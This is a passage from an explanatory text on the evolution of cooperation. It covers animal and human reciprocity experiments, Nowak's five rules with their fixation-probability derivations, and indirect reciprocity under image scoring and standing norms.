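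The black hamlet, a reef fish, trades eggs. Each fish produces both eggs and sperm, and eggs are scarcer, so a fish could gain by fertilizing its partner's eggs and then taking its own to another fish. Instead, partners divide their eggs into parcels and take turns releasing and fertilizing them. Eric Fischer, who described this in 1980, interpreted it as tit for tat. Hammerstein points out that if the two fish had to stay together, neither would gain by withholding eggs, because both need their eggs fertilized before nightfall. The temptation is to leave, and dividing the eggs into parcels reduces it. With five parcels each, a deserter fertilizes only a fifth of its partner's eggs without giving any in return, and must then find another partner before dark.

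Impala limit the risk in a similar way when they remove ticks from each other's heads and necks. They groom in short alternating bouts, so the animal that starts can lose only one bout of effort. Adults groom unrelated partners and receive about as much grooming as they give.

### Leaving partners and waiting for rewards

Three decades after Trivers's article, Hammerstein found only a modest number of convincing animal examples, although reciprocity should be widespread according to the models. He argued that one reason for this gap is that players in the models cannot leave.

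Suppose that a defector exploits a TFT player once, leaves, and takes k rounds to find another. If it earns nothing while searching, it averages b/(1 + k) per round over many partners, while two TFT players average b − c. Exploiting and leaving is unprofitable only if

b/(1 + k) < b − c, which simplifies to k > c/(b − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, reciprocators can earn more than a defector only if the defector's search for a new partner takes more than half a round. If new partners are available immediately, the defector earns 3 in every round and the reciprocators earn 2, however long they stay together.

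Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar argued in 1993 that mobility restricts cooperation, though suspicion of strangers can counteract this. The ability to leave can also protect cooperators. Some fish travel long distances to have cleaner fish remove their parasites. They seem to choose among cleaners according to what they offer, so a cleaner that cheats may lose its client. People in laboratory networks also cooperate more when they can break off contact with defectors. Repeated meetings alone therefore don't show that two animals are in a repeated game of the kind Axelrod studied, since they may keep meeting because each has chosen to stay.

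Hammerstein's other main argument is that if animals have to learn to reciprocate, a long delay between giving and receiving help should prevent them from learning it. An animal easily associates a stomach ache with its last meal, but not with one it ate a week ago. Harley's relative payoff sum rule has this problem even with a delay of one round, because it credits each payoff to the action just performed, while a TFT partner repays help in the next round. An animal that cooperates and then defects receives the repayment while defecting, which strengthens its tendency to defect.

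Two experiments with captive blue jays support the argument. Clements and Stephens (1995) had the birds play a repeated prisoner's dilemma for food in which the reward for defecting came at once and the reward for cooperating came slightly later. The jays did not learn to keep cooperating. In 2002 Stephens and colleagues let the food collect in a transparent box that stayed closed for a while, so that neither action brought food sooner. The jays sustained cooperation, but only with partners that reciprocated. They therefore needed both equal delays and a reciprocating partner to keep cooperating.

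Other species may be less sensitive to delay. *Impulsiveness does not prevent cooperation from emerging but reduces its occurrence* drew that conclusion from an experiment with zebra finches. In *Cognitive and Motivational Requirements for the Emergence of Cooperation*, five rats played with food pellets and tail pinches as payoffs, against a partner whose moves the experimenters controlled according to TFT. The rats cooperated in 63% of trials in the second session and 58% once their behaviour had settled. This shows that rats can learn from a reciprocating partner, but not that they would reciprocate themselves, because the partner had no choice.

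An animal that remembers its partner's last move must also interpret it. A bat that gives no blood may be refusing to help or may have found none that night. Hammerstein therefore thinks theorists underestimate the mental abilities that TFT requires.

### Starlings that swap roles over years

Hammerstein concluded that animals reciprocate mostly over short periods. The most important evidence against this is a study of superb starlings in East Africa. These birds live in groups of relatives and nonrelatives, and some help raise other birds' chicks. According to Columbia News' *New Study Shows That Birds Form Bonds*, the researchers observed hundreds of birds over 40 breeding seasons, from 2002 to 2021, and used DNA to work out which were related. ScienceBlog reports more than 12,000 helping events by 563 helpers at 410 nests.

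In *A cryptic role for reciprocal helping in a cooperatively breeding bird* (2025), Alexis Earl, Dustin Rubenstein, Carter and colleagues reported that starlings favoured relatives but often helped nonrelatives even when they could have helped kin. Some pairs also swapped roles over their lifetimes, with each bird helping when the other bred. Carter, who had also studied the vampire bats, writes in *Latest paper* (2025) that detecting this took decades of observation.

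Starlings may also help nonrelatives because larger groups survive and breed better, as Cosmos' *It takes a village* describes. That would explain why a bird helps nonrelatives in general, but not why particular pairs help each other. Lasting attachments might explain the pairs, as they might among bats. Smithsonian Magazine's *These Colorful Birds Form Long-Term Friendships by Helping Out With Babysitting* quotes Rubenstein as saying that the study's findings are among the strongest evidence for reciprocity outside humans. But the study was observational, so it could not show that a starling stops helping a partner that fails to return the favour.

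The result weakens Hammerstein's claim about short periods more than his claim about leaving. Starlings that swap roles must stay in contact for years, and his argument allows for reciprocity under that condition. The result also suggests that reciprocity may seem rare partly because most field studies are too short to detect it.

### Does the chance of meeting again matter to people?

In 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan had people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which the chance of another round, w, was fixed and known. Cooperation increased with w, but only modestly. Each person played one repeated game under each set of conditions, against a programmed opponent. Later experimenters let people play many games with different partners. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, combined data from 15 such papers, with 2,415 participants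 and 157,170 choices. They estimated how people would have played Roth and Murnighan's game, whose payoffs are equivalent to a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. The table gives the percentage who cooperate in the first round.

| | w = 0.105 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.895 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and Murnighan's result | 19% | 30% | 36% |
| Estimate for a player's first game | 49% | 55% | 62% |
| Estimate for the seventh game | 30% | 49% | 69% |
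| Estimate for the fifteenth game | 20% | 50% | 81% |

The theory thus predicts experienced players' behaviour much better than beginners'. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005), Dal Bó found more cooperation when a game might continue after each round than when it had the same expected length but a known last round. The effect of w therefore does not come only from making games longer.

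Cooperation does not unravel completely in games with a known end, however. Selten and Rolf Stoecker (1986) had people play a series of prisoner's dilemma games, each with a new partner and a fixed number of rounds. Players learned to defect near the end, but defection usually did not spread back close to the first round. They suggested that each player plans to start defecting in a certain round, then moves that round earlier after meeting someone who defects sooner, or later after meeting someone who is still cooperating at that point. In simulations, this way of learning preserved much of the cooperation.

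Whether cooperation can be an equilibrium also matters, but it doesn't determine what people do. In the seventh game, 49% of players cooperated in the first round when mutual cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 14% when it could not. A better predictor is whether TFT does better than ALLD when half of the possible partners play each strategy. This requires

w > (T + P − S − R)/(T − S), which in the donation game simplifies to w > 2c/(b + c).

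With b = 3 and c = 1, TFT can resist defectors whenever w is at least 1/3, but w must exceed 1/2 for TFT to earn more than ALLD when a player is equally likely to meet either strategy. At w = 1/2, a TFT player earns 4 against TFT and −1 against ALLD, while a defector earns 3 and 0, so both average 1.5. Rand and Nowak, in *Human cooperation* (2013), found that the amount by which w exceeded this threshold accounted for 81% of the variation in first-round cooperation across 14 experimental conditions. About 40% of players cooperated when w was exactly at the threshold.

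Cooperation can still vary widely above the threshold. In three of the treatments that Dal Bó and Fréchette analysed, w was 0.875 and the condition held, but first-round cooperation in the seventh game ranged from 30% to 86%. In the treatment with 86%, cooperating was the better choice if 5% of partners reciprocated, while in the other two it took about 30%. People are most willing to cooperate when they need only a little confidence in their partners, and experience affects that confidence. Players were 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round with a new partner if their previous partner had cooperated in the first round.

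Personality seems to matter less. Dal Bó and Fréchette found no consistent effect of altruism, patience or attitudes to risk when cooperation could be an equilibrium. Most players appear to cooperate because they expect to gain from it.

Direct reciprocity works less well in groups. According to Rand and Nowak, cooperation almost always breaks down when people repeatedly contribute to a common fund, because nobody can withhold help from one member without hurting the rest. Cooperation recovers when members can also reward or punish each other individually.

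### Inferring strategies from moves

First-round choices do not show how players respond to defection. When two people cooperate throughout a game, each could be using TFT, Grim, ALLC or win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS), because these strategies differ only after a defection. Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore developed a statistical method that combines each player's choices over several games. It assumes that each player uses one strategy from a given list but sometimes makes mistakes, and it finds the proportions of players using each strategy that make the observed moves most likely.

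In most experiments without imposed errors, ALLD, Grim and TFT account for the majority of players. The proportions depend strongly on the game. In one treatment with a high temptation to defect and w = 0.5, the estimated share of ALLD was 91%. In another, with a low temptation and w = 0.75, TFT's share was 55% and ALLD's was zero. WSLS never had a sizeable share, despite its success in many simulations.

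These estimates depend on which strategies researchers list. If researchers leave out a popular strategy, the method assigns its users to the most similar one listed. Asking people to write down a complete strategy avoids this problem, but may make them plan in a way they otherwise would not. Dal Bó and Fréchette tried both methods with the same people and got broadly similar results.

### How people respond to mistakes

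Adding errors to an experiment makes strategies easier to distinguish, because even committed cooperators then see their partners defect. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play donation games with w = 7/8. In most games, a computer reversed each move with probability 1/8. Players knew this probability and saw when the computer had reversed their own move, but could not tell whether a partner's defection was intentional.

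Fudenberg and colleagues call a strategy lenient if it does not retaliate for a single defection, and forgiving if it can cooperate again after retaliating. Earlier sections used "forgiving a defection" to mean something closer to their leniency. Tit for two tats is both lenient and forgiving. A version of Grim that waits for three bad rounds before defecting for ever is lenient but not forgiving. The table gives results from the last four games each person played. The last two columns overlap, and both include ALLC.

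| b/c | Error rate | Rounds in which players cooperated | Lenient strategies | Forgiving strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1/8 | 32% | 18% | 31% |
| 2 | 1/8 | 49% | 62% | 29% |
| 2.5 | 1/8 | 61% | 60% | 44% |
| 4 | 1/8 | 59% | 63% | 57% |
| 4 | 1/16 | 82% | 82% | 78% |
| 4 | 0 | 78% | 40% | 53% |

Cooperation was lowest at b/c = 1.5, the only ratio at which it could not be an equilibrium. Errors made people more lenient, as the theory of noisy games suggests. At b/c = 4, players kept cooperating after a partner's first defection 42% of the time without errors, 77% with an error rate of 1/16 and 66% with a rate of 1/8. Many said they had assumed the defection was a mistake. It is unclear why players were more lenient at the lower error rate.

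The models limited to memory-one strategies did less well. They predict defection at b/c = 2 and 2.5, where people cooperated in about half of all rounds or more. At b/c = 4 they predict WSLS, but Fudenberg and colleagues found no evidence that anyone used it. It would also have done badly, earning an expected 25.4 per game compared with 29.7 for tit for two tats. Only about a third of players in the games with errors used strategies based on no more than the previous round, compared with about three-quarters in games without errors.

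Players had not settled on an equilibrium either. Tit for two tats did best among the strategies people used at b/c = 4. A player could have earned slightly more by defecting in the first round and then switching to it, but nobody seems to have discovered this. ALLD would earn only 21.0, yet 23% of players used it. Many of them almost never tried cooperating, so they had little chance to learn that cooperating earned more. A later team successfully replicated the study, according to FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in an atlas of replications.

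### Generous tit for tat or win-stay, lose-shift?

An earlier experiment seemed to show that most people do play something like WSLS. In 1996 Claus Wedekind and Milinski had students play the prisoner's dilemma for money, moving simultaneously in some games and taking turns in others. Simulations had favoured WSLS for simultaneous moves and generous tit for tat (GTFT) for alternating ones. Taking turns is probably more realistic. *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* points out that bats that donate blood and people who ask for favours rarely exchange help at the same moment. Wedekind and Milinski classified about 70% of players as similar to WSLS and 30% as similar to GTFT in both versions of the game. According to the textbook *Frozen Evolution*, the players were 58 first-year biology students, who used information from several past rounds and did better than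 either simple strategy would have.

The classification relied on what players did after defecting against a cooperator. WSLS defects again, while GTFT cooperates. Most students rarely cooperated, which fits WSLS, but Grim also defects in this situation. After mutual defection, WSLS cooperates and Grim does not. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that the students rarely cooperated then either, so their behaviour looks more like some form of Grim.

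GTFT does not fit Fudenberg and colleagues' data well either, although their players were often generous. When the researchers added strategies that forgive at random to their analysis, they found that most of the leniency came from players who looked back more than one round. People do tolerate some defections, as GTFT predicts, but most seem to decide which ones to tolerate by considering a longer history.

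People also respond to how a partner divides the gains. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* reports games between people and programs that used extortionate or generous zero-determinant strategies. People cooperated 68% of the time with generous programs and only 34% with extortionate ones, although both gave them similar incentives to cooperate. Cooperation rose from 53% in the first ten rounds to 76% in the last ten with generous programs, but only from 30% to 40% with extortionate ones. As a result, the generous programs earned over 18% more. Unlike the partners in Press and Dyson's calculations, these people gave up some of their own earnings by cooperating so little, which made extortion unprofitable.

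## Nowak's five rules and the method behind them

*Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes direct reciprocity and four other ways in which selection can favour helping. It gives each a simple rule, a value that b/c must exceed before cooperation can evolve.

In kin selection, individuals help relatives, who are likely to carry the same genes. In indirect reciprocity, people who help gain a reputation that makes others more likely to help them. In network reciprocity, individuals interact only with their neighbours, so cooperators can form clusters and help each other. In group selection, groups of cooperators grow and divide faster than groups of defectors.

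| Mechanism | b/c must exceed | Meaning of the symbols | Requirement when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kin selection | 1/r | r: relatedness of donor and recipient | r above 1/3 |
| Direct reciprocity | 1/w | w: chance that the same two players meet for another round | w above 1/3 |
| Indirect reciprocity | 1/q | q: chance of knowing another player's reputation | q above 1/3 |
| Network reciprocity | k | k: average number of neighbours | k below 3 |
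| Group selection | 1 + n/m | n: maximum group size; m: number of groups | n below 2m |

With these payoffs, selection favours helping a full sibling (r = 1/2), which requires b/c to exceed 2, but not a cousin (r = 1/8), which requires it to exceed 8. The rule for direct reciprocity is the condition derived earlier for tit for tat to resist defectors. Indirect reciprocity requires players to know the reputations of more than a third of the people they meet. Cooperation can spread on a network where everyone has two neighbours, but not where everyone has three. Group selection requires more than five groups if groups have up to ten members.

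The kin selection rule is the oldest of the five. Hamilton published it in 1964, and biologists usually write it as rb > c. In *How Populations Cohere*, Nowak and Sigmund (2007) retell the story that the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane anticipated the rule in a pub when he said he would jump into a river to save two brothers or eight cousins. His relatedness to two brothers, at one-half each, or to eight cousins, at one-eighth each, adds up to one, the same as his relatedness to himself. The only witness was his student Maynard Smith, and Nowak and Sigmund wonder how far to trust Maynard Smith's memory.

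### Turning a mechanism into a game

The theories behind the five rules use very different mathematics. To compare them, Nowak reduced each one to a four-payoff game between cooperators and defectors. Taylor and Nowak (2007) describe this in *Transforming the Dilemma* as a transformation of the prisoner's dilemma. In a single encounter, a defector does better than a cooperator against either type of partner. A mechanism changes the payoffs so that this is no longer true.

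The next table shows two such transformations for b = 3 and c = 1. Under direct reciprocity, "cooperator" means a player of tit for tat (TFT), and the payoffs are expected totals.

| Player and partner | Single encounter | Kin selection, r = 1/2 | Direct reciprocity, w = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator with cooperator (α) | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Cooperator with defector (β) | −1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Defector with cooperator (γ) | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
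| Defector with defector (δ) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nowak then applied three tests to the transformed payoffs.

| Test | Condition | Share of cooperators at which they must do better than defectors |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary stability (ESS) | α > γ | Almost everyone |
| Risk dominance | α + β > γ + δ | One half |
| Advantage in a finite population | α + 2β > γ + 2δ | One third |

The first test is narrower than Maynard Smith's definition of an ESS because the only mutants it includes are defectors. TFT can pass the test even though ALLC can drift into a TFT population.

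Risk dominance, a term from the economists John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, matters when both cooperation and defection are stable. Cooperation then spreads if the share of cooperators is above some threshold and disappears if it is below. If the threshold is less than one half, cooperation is risk-dominant, so more of the possible starting shares lead to cooperation than to defection.

### Fixation probability and the one-third rule

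The third test allows for chance in a finite population. A mutant's fixation probability is the chance that its descendants eventually make up the whole population. For a neutral mutant among N individuals it is 1/N, because one of the N will eventually be the ancestor of everybody and each has the same chance. Nowak calls cooperation "advantageous" if a lone cooperator's fixation probability is greater than 1/N.

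In 2004, Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues calculated the probability in *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations*. Individuals in their model reproduce one at a time, as in the model of Imhof and colleagues. Fitness is 1 − ω + ω × payoff, where ω is the intensity of selection. When ω is small, the game has little effect on who reproduces.

Let f₁ and g₁ be the fitness of cooperators and defectors when there is one cooperator, f₂ and g₂ their fitness when there are two, and so on. The fixation probability of a lone cooperator is

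1/(1 + g₁/f₁ + g₁g₂/(f₁f₂) + … + g₁g₂…g_{N−1}/(f₁f₂…f_{N−1})).

If everyone is equally fit, each of the N terms in the denominator equals 1, so the probability is 1/N. For one TFT player among 99 defectors, with b = 3, c = 1, w = 0.9 and ω = 0.001, the fixation probability is about 1.2%, compared with 1% for a neutral mutant. The TFT player has a lower payoff than the defectors at first, but if chance raises the number of TFT players to seven, they do better than the defectors. Selection can therefore favour TFT replacing ALLD from a single individual, without the clusters that Axelrod and Hamilton relied on.

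Nowak and his co-authors found that in a large population under weak selection, a mutant strategy is advantageous if it would do better than the common one when mutants make up a third of the population. *The One-Third Law of Evolutionary Dynamics* (Ohtsuki, Bordalo and Nowak, 2007) explained why the fraction is a third.

1. Most invasions fail early, so a population is more often in states with few mutants than in states with many.
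2. Only steps that change the number of mutants matter. Between the arrival of a nearly neutral mutant and its extinction or fixation, the average number of such steps that start from j mutants is 2(N − j)/N. In a population of 100, this is 1.98 for one mutant, 1 for 50 mutants and 0.02 for 99.
3. Averaged over all these steps, individuals of both types meet the common type twice as often as they meet mutants.
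4. Mutants therefore average (α + 2β)/3 over the course of an invasion and the common type averages (γ + 2δ)/3, which are the two sides of Nowak's third test divided by three.

Small populations are less favourable to reciprocity, because a player that helps one of only a few competitors puts itself at a disadvantage. With Axelrod's payoffs, TFT is advantageous in a large population if games last more than three rounds on average. That average must exceed 6.75 rounds in a population of four and 10.5 in a population of three.

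Very large populations are also unfavourable unless selection is extremely weak. For any fixed value of ω, the chance that a lone TFT player's descendants take over falls towards zero as the population grows, because selection removes them while they are still rare. The one-third rule therefore holds only if selection is weak even relative to population size. Ohtsuki and colleagues note that under stronger selection, the share at which mutants begin to do better must be lower than a third. The rule may also fail when population size fluctuates, according to *Fixation probabilities in populations under demographic fluctuations*.

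### Why the three tests agree for kin selection

Suppose that all encounters are between individuals with relatedness r. Using a method that Maynard Smith had applied to the Hawk–Dove game, Nowak added the partner's payoff, multiplied by r, to each player's own. A cooperator that meets a defector loses c, but its relative gains b, so its adjusted payoff is br − c. The four payoffs are

- α = (b − c)(1 + r)
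- β = br − c
- γ = b − cr
- δ = 0

The advantage of cooperating is α − γ against a cooperator and β − δ against a defector, and both equal br − c. Cooperators therefore have the same advantage over defectors however common cooperators are. The ESS test requires br − c to be positive, risk dominance requires 2(br − c) to be positive, and the third test requires 3(br − c) to be positive. All three give b/c > 1/r.

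The biologist Alan Grafen proposed another method, which keeps the payoffs the same but changes who meets whom. Each individual has a share r of its encounters with relatives that use its own strategy, and the rest with random members of the population. Among defectors, a rare cooperator receives b in a share r of its encounters and always loses c, so it averages br − c while the defectors average 0. Among cooperators, a rare defector averages b(1 − r) while the cooperators average b − c. In both cases, the cooperators' average minus the defectors' is br − c, as before. Nowak notes that an exact treatment of sexual reproduction is more complicated, and biologists still dispute how general Hamilton's rule is.

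This neat agreement depends on the donation game, in which defecting saves c whatever the partner does. With Axelrod's payoffs, defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector. Taylor and Nowak worked out what happens with general payoffs under the first method. Defectors can keep out cooperators only if

r < (P − S)/(T − P),

and cooperators can keep out defectors only if

r > (T − R)/(R − S).

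For Axelrod's values, these limits are 1/4 and 2/3. The relatedness of siblings, 1/2, lies between them, so neither type can exclude the other, and the population settles at two-thirds cooperators. Cooperation is then risk-dominant and advantageous, but it is not an ESS. Under Grafen's method, with the same payoffs and relatedness, cooperators do better than defectors in every mixture of the two. The two methods give the same results for the donation game, but not for every prisoner's dilemma.

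### Why they differ for direct reciprocity

Repetition changes only one of the donation game's four payoffs. Two TFT players now expect (b − c)/(1 − w) instead of b − c. A TFT player still loses c to a defector, who gains b, because all the payoffs in that pairing come from the first round. Two defectors still earn nothing. The tests become

- for an ESS, (b − c)/(1 − w) > b
- for risk dominance, (b − c)/(1 − w) − c > b
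- for advantage, (b − c)/(1 − w) − 2c > b

Each test gives more weight than the one before to meetings with defectors, in which TFT loses c. Solving each of the three tests for b/c gives a different threshold.

| Test | b/c must exceed | When w = 1/2 | When w = 0.9 | Value that w must exceed when b = 3 and c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESS | 1/w | 2 | 1.11 | 1/3 |
| Risk dominance | (2 − w)/w | 3 | 1.22 | 1/2 |
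| Advantage | (3 − 2w)/w | 4 | 1.33 | 3/5 |

For b = 3, c = 1 and w = 1/2, TFT passes the first test by 4 to 3, ties on the second at 3 each, and fails the third by 2 to 3. It can resist defectors once established, but selection opposes a single TFT mutant taking over the population. In long games the tests become almost equivalent.

The threshold for risk dominance is equivalent to the earlier condition w > 2c/(b + c), which predicted people's first-round choices better than whether cooperation could be an equilibrium did.

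Nowak's rule for direct reciprocity is the weakest of the three conditions. The same is true of indirect reciprocity, which has the same thresholds with q in place of w. For the other three mechanisms, all three conditions are identical. Satisfying a rule therefore has different consequences under different mechanisms. Under kin selection, if b/c exceeds 1/r, cooperators do better than defectors even when they are rare. Under direct reciprocity, if b/c exceeds 1/w, TFT does better only once it is common enough, and ALLD remains stable however long the games last. Reciprocators also have to play a conditional strategy, while kin selection, networks and groups can support individuals that always cooperate.

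### What the direct reciprocity rule leaves out

The derivation compares TFT only with ALLD and assumes that nobody makes mistakes. Nowak defends this by arguing that if TFT cannot resist ALLD, no cooperative strategy can. His claim holds for strategies whose users always cooperate with one another. Each of these users expects a total payoff of (b − c)/(1 − w). A player who always defects against them gets b in the first round and at least zero in every later round, since the worst they can do is stop helping. If b/c is below 1/w, b alone exceeds the cooperators' payoff, so no form of retaliation can deter defection.

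But a strategy can fail even when b/c is above 1/w. Win-stay, lose-shift needs a higher ratio to resist ALLD, and TFT does badly when ALLC is available or players make mistakes.

Taylor and Nowak's version for general payoffs, w > (T − R)/(T − P), also considers only ALLD mutants. With Axelrod's payoffs this threshold is too low, because keeping out a mutant that alternates between defecting and cooperating requires a higher w.

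Delay also raises the threshold. Nowak and Sigmund point out that the rule gives distant benefits the same weight as immediate ones, an assumption that is unlikely to hold in evolution. If a payoff in the next round is worth only 80% of the same payoff now, a continuation probability of 0.5 has the same effect as one of 0.4 without the discount, and the threshold for b/c rises from 2 to 2.5.

Nowak and Sigmund call the five rules "laws of nature", which is too strong, at least for direct reciprocity, where the rule is only a minimum requirement for cooperation. Taylor and Nowak are more cautious about the other rules, and accept that different models of kin selection, groups and networks might give slightly different results.

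Each rule also covers only one mechanism, although animals that live with relatives often meet them repeatedly. Ale, Brown and Sullivan (2013), in *Evolution of Cooperation*, combined kin selection with reciprocity and found that a little reciprocity can greatly reduce the relatedness that cooperation requires. In the earlier calculation for clusters of reciprocators, with b = 3, c = 1 and w = 1/2, TFT can spread among defectors if more than a fifth of its games are with other TFT players. If relatives supply those games, as in Grafen's method, r has to exceed only 1/5, rather than the 1/3 required without repetition. Without relatives, TFT could not spread from rarity by selection. Cooperation could therefore start among half-siblings (r = 1/4), where neither mechanism alone would start it.

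### Mechanisms outside the five

Nowak did not claim that the list was complete. The most prominent omission is punishment, in which a player gives something up to harm a defector. Nowak doubted that punishment could be a mechanism by itself, because the existing models all combined it with another mechanism, such as indirect reciprocity, group selection or network reciprocity. Taylor and Nowak denied that it is a mechanism, arguing that it adds a third action to the game and that the reason for using that action still comes from reciprocity. Players use direct reciprocity when they punish those who defected against them, and indirect reciprocity when they punish those who defected against others.

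This is a reasonable way to classify punishment, but punishment still matters because an extra action can change how much cooperation a population achieves. *Cooperation dynamics between persuasion-prone and persuasion-averse populations under random sequential guidance* (2026) notes that punishment may also provoke retaliation and destabilize a group.

Voluntary participation can also help cooperation survive. If players can stay out and accept a modest but safe payoff, defectors lose their advantage when few cooperators are left to exploit, because staying out then pays better than meeting another defector. Cooperators, defectors and non-participants usually rise and fall in turn. Taylor and Nowak call this a relaxed dilemma, since some cooperation can persist even in a well-mixed population. Christoph Hauert, who helped develop these models, lists both voluntary participation and punishment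 among the things that promote and sustain cooperation.

Cooperators might also recognize each other by an arbitrary label. Biologists call such a label a green beard, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. A mutant that grows the beard but does not help could undermine this cooperation. Taylor and Nowak thought it unclear whether green beards could sustain cooperation on their own or only where individuals interact locally, in which case the mechanism would be network reciprocity.

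People may also choose their partners, keeping links with cooperators and breaking them with defectors. Taylor and Nowak consider this a powerful way to obtain cooperation, but they classify it as a special form of direct reciprocity because cooperators' relationships last longer. The simple rule does not cover this case, because it uses the same w for every pair, while here w depends on how the partners behave.

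Nowak's list is still the standard one. The 2026 article on persuasion introduces the five rules as the established core mechanisms, although others have proposed additions. *Dynamic utility* (2020), for example, proposes a "sixth reciprocity mechanism" in its subtitle.

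## Indirect reciprocity: helping those with a good reputation

People often help someone they will never meet again. Trivers mentioned in 1971 that the return for such a favour might come from a third party. The biologist Richard Alexander later called this indirect reciprocity and argued that moral systems are based on it. It works only if some people refuse to help defectors, but anyone who refuses may look like a defector too.

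### One-off meetings

Nowak derived the rule for indirect reciprocity from a donation game between two players who meet once. Defectors never help. Discriminators help unless they know the other player is a defector, and they know any given player's reputation with probability q. A discriminator therefore helps a defector with probability 1 − q, losing c while the defector gains b.

| Player and partner | Average payoff | b = 3, c = 1, q = 0.5 | b = 3, c = 1, q = 0.8 |
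|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminator with discriminator | b − c | 2 | 2 |
| Discriminator with defector | −c(1 − q) | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Defector with discriminator | b(1 − q) | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Defector with defector | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Discriminators can keep out defectors if they do better against each other than a defector does against them:

b − c > b(1 − q), which simplifies to q > c/b.

The rule has the same form as the one for direct reciprocity because a defector exploits discriminators in a fraction 1 − q of their meetings, just as it exploits a tit for tat player in a fraction 1 − w of the expected rounds.

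Discriminators spread among defectors only once their share of the population exceeds c(1 − q)/[q(b − c)], which is one half when q is 0.5 and one eighth when q is 0.8.

The derivation assumes that only defectors have bad reputations, so a discriminator who refuses to help a defector keeps a good one. It doesn't explain how people acquire their reputations, and whether the assumption is realistic depends on how observers judge refusals.

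### Image scoring

*Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) presents a model in which players' reputations depend only on what they do. Each player starts with an image score of zero, which rises by one when the player helps and falls by one when the player refuses. Each player also inherits a number k and helps anyone whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to 5, so a player with k = −5 always helps and one with k = 6 never does.

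Nowak and Sigmund simulated 100 players with b = 1 and c = 0.1. In each generation, they drew 125 random pairs of a donor and a recipient, so a player took part in 2.5 encounters on average and almost never met the same partner twice. Players then left offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The population started with a random mixture of strategies, and within 166 generations every player used k = 0, the strictest strategy that still helps newcomers.

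When mutation kept introducing other strategies, cooperation repeatedly collapsed and recovered. Strategies that helped almost everyone drifted into populations of discriminators, defectors then exploited these helpers, and strict discriminators eventually displaced the defectors. Cooperation lasted much longer when the simulation excluded unconditional helpers, as one would expect, since ALLC similarly makes tit for tat populations vulnerable to defectors.

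Cooperation also depended on what share of the group knew how a donor had behaved. In another set of simulations, an average of ten randomly chosen observers saw each encounter, which is about half of a group of 20 but only a tenth of a group of 100. Only these observers and the recipient updated the donor's score. Cooperative strategies made up 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100.

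A simplified version with two scores, good and bad, led to the condition q > c/b. It also showed that players must live long enough for their reputations to matter. The average number of rounds in a lifetime must exceed

(bq + c)/(bq − c).

With b = 3 and c = 1, this is two rounds if players know every reputation, five if they know half of them and eleven if they know 40%.

### Why refuse to help a defector?

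In 2001 Olof Leimar and Hammerstein objected that refusing to help a defector lowers a discriminator's score, so discriminating brings no net advantage. Nowak and Sigmund had acknowledged this effect, but it damages the theory more than they had suggested.

Suppose that a player's score depends only on its last action as a donor, that everyone acts once as donor and once as recipient in each round, and that everybody else discriminates. A donor who refuses to help someone with a bad score saves the cost c but gets a bad score itself, which reduces the help it can expect in the next round by qb. The donor therefore does best to refuse everyone if q is below c/b, and to help everyone, including defectors, if q is above c/b, as indirect reciprocity requires. Scores that build up over several rounds reduce this problem, because a player who has helped often can refuse a few times and still have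 a good score, although each refusal lowers it.

If nobody makes mistakes, discriminators never refuse each other, and ALLC only ties with them. But once some intended donations fail, even well-meaning players sometimes have bad scores. ALLC then does better than the discriminators, whose share falls towards c/(qb), which is one third when b = 3, c = 1 and players have full information. At that point a player gains exactly as much from a good score as they give up to maintain it. Defectors therefore do as well as everyone else, and can take over if the number of discriminators falls slightly by chance. Panchanathan and Boyd concluded in *A tale of two defectors* that image scoring cannot support indirect reciprocity when players make errors. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* (2026) still gives this as the main reason to doubt the strategy.

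Bad scores also spread from one discriminator to another, because anyone who refuses a player with a bad score gets one too. Better information can therefore destroy cooperation under this way of judging. Suppose everyone discriminates and 1% of intended donations fail. If players know half of all reputations, 98% of them have good scores in the long run. If they know nine-tenths, 91% do. If they know every reputation, each bad score produces another in the next round and failed donations add more, so the share of good scores falls to 37% after 100 rounds and eventually to zero.

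### Justified refusals

The remedy is to consider whom a donor refused to help. Under a norm called standing, a person loses a good reputation only by refusing to help someone who has one. Contrite tit for tat applies a similar rule to a single partner. Suppose Ana refuses to help Ben, who has a good reputation. Clara then refuses to help Ana, and Dan has to decide whether to help Clara.

| Event | Under image scoring | Under standing |
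|---|---|---|
| Ana refuses Ben | Ana becomes bad | Ana becomes bad |
| Clara refuses Ana | Clara becomes bad | Clara stays good |
| Dan meets Clara | Dan refuses and becomes bad | Dan helps and stays good |

With b = 3 and c = 1, Clara saves 1 by refusing Ana in both cases. Under image scoring, she then loses the 3 she would have received from Dan. Under standing she loses nothing, so discriminators do slightly better than ALLC, which wastes c on every player with a bad reputation. With full information and the same 1% of failed donations, about 99% of discriminators have good reputations at any time. *A tale of two defectors* proved that cooperation based on standing can be evolutionarily stable despite errors.

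Standing requires more information, however. To judge Clara, Dan must know not only that she refused Ana but also that Ana had a bad reputation. Ana's reputation in turn depends on whether Ben deserved help, and so on into the past. People can avoid tracing this history if everyone keeps an up-to-date record of everyone else's reputation, but these records have to agree.

### The leading eight

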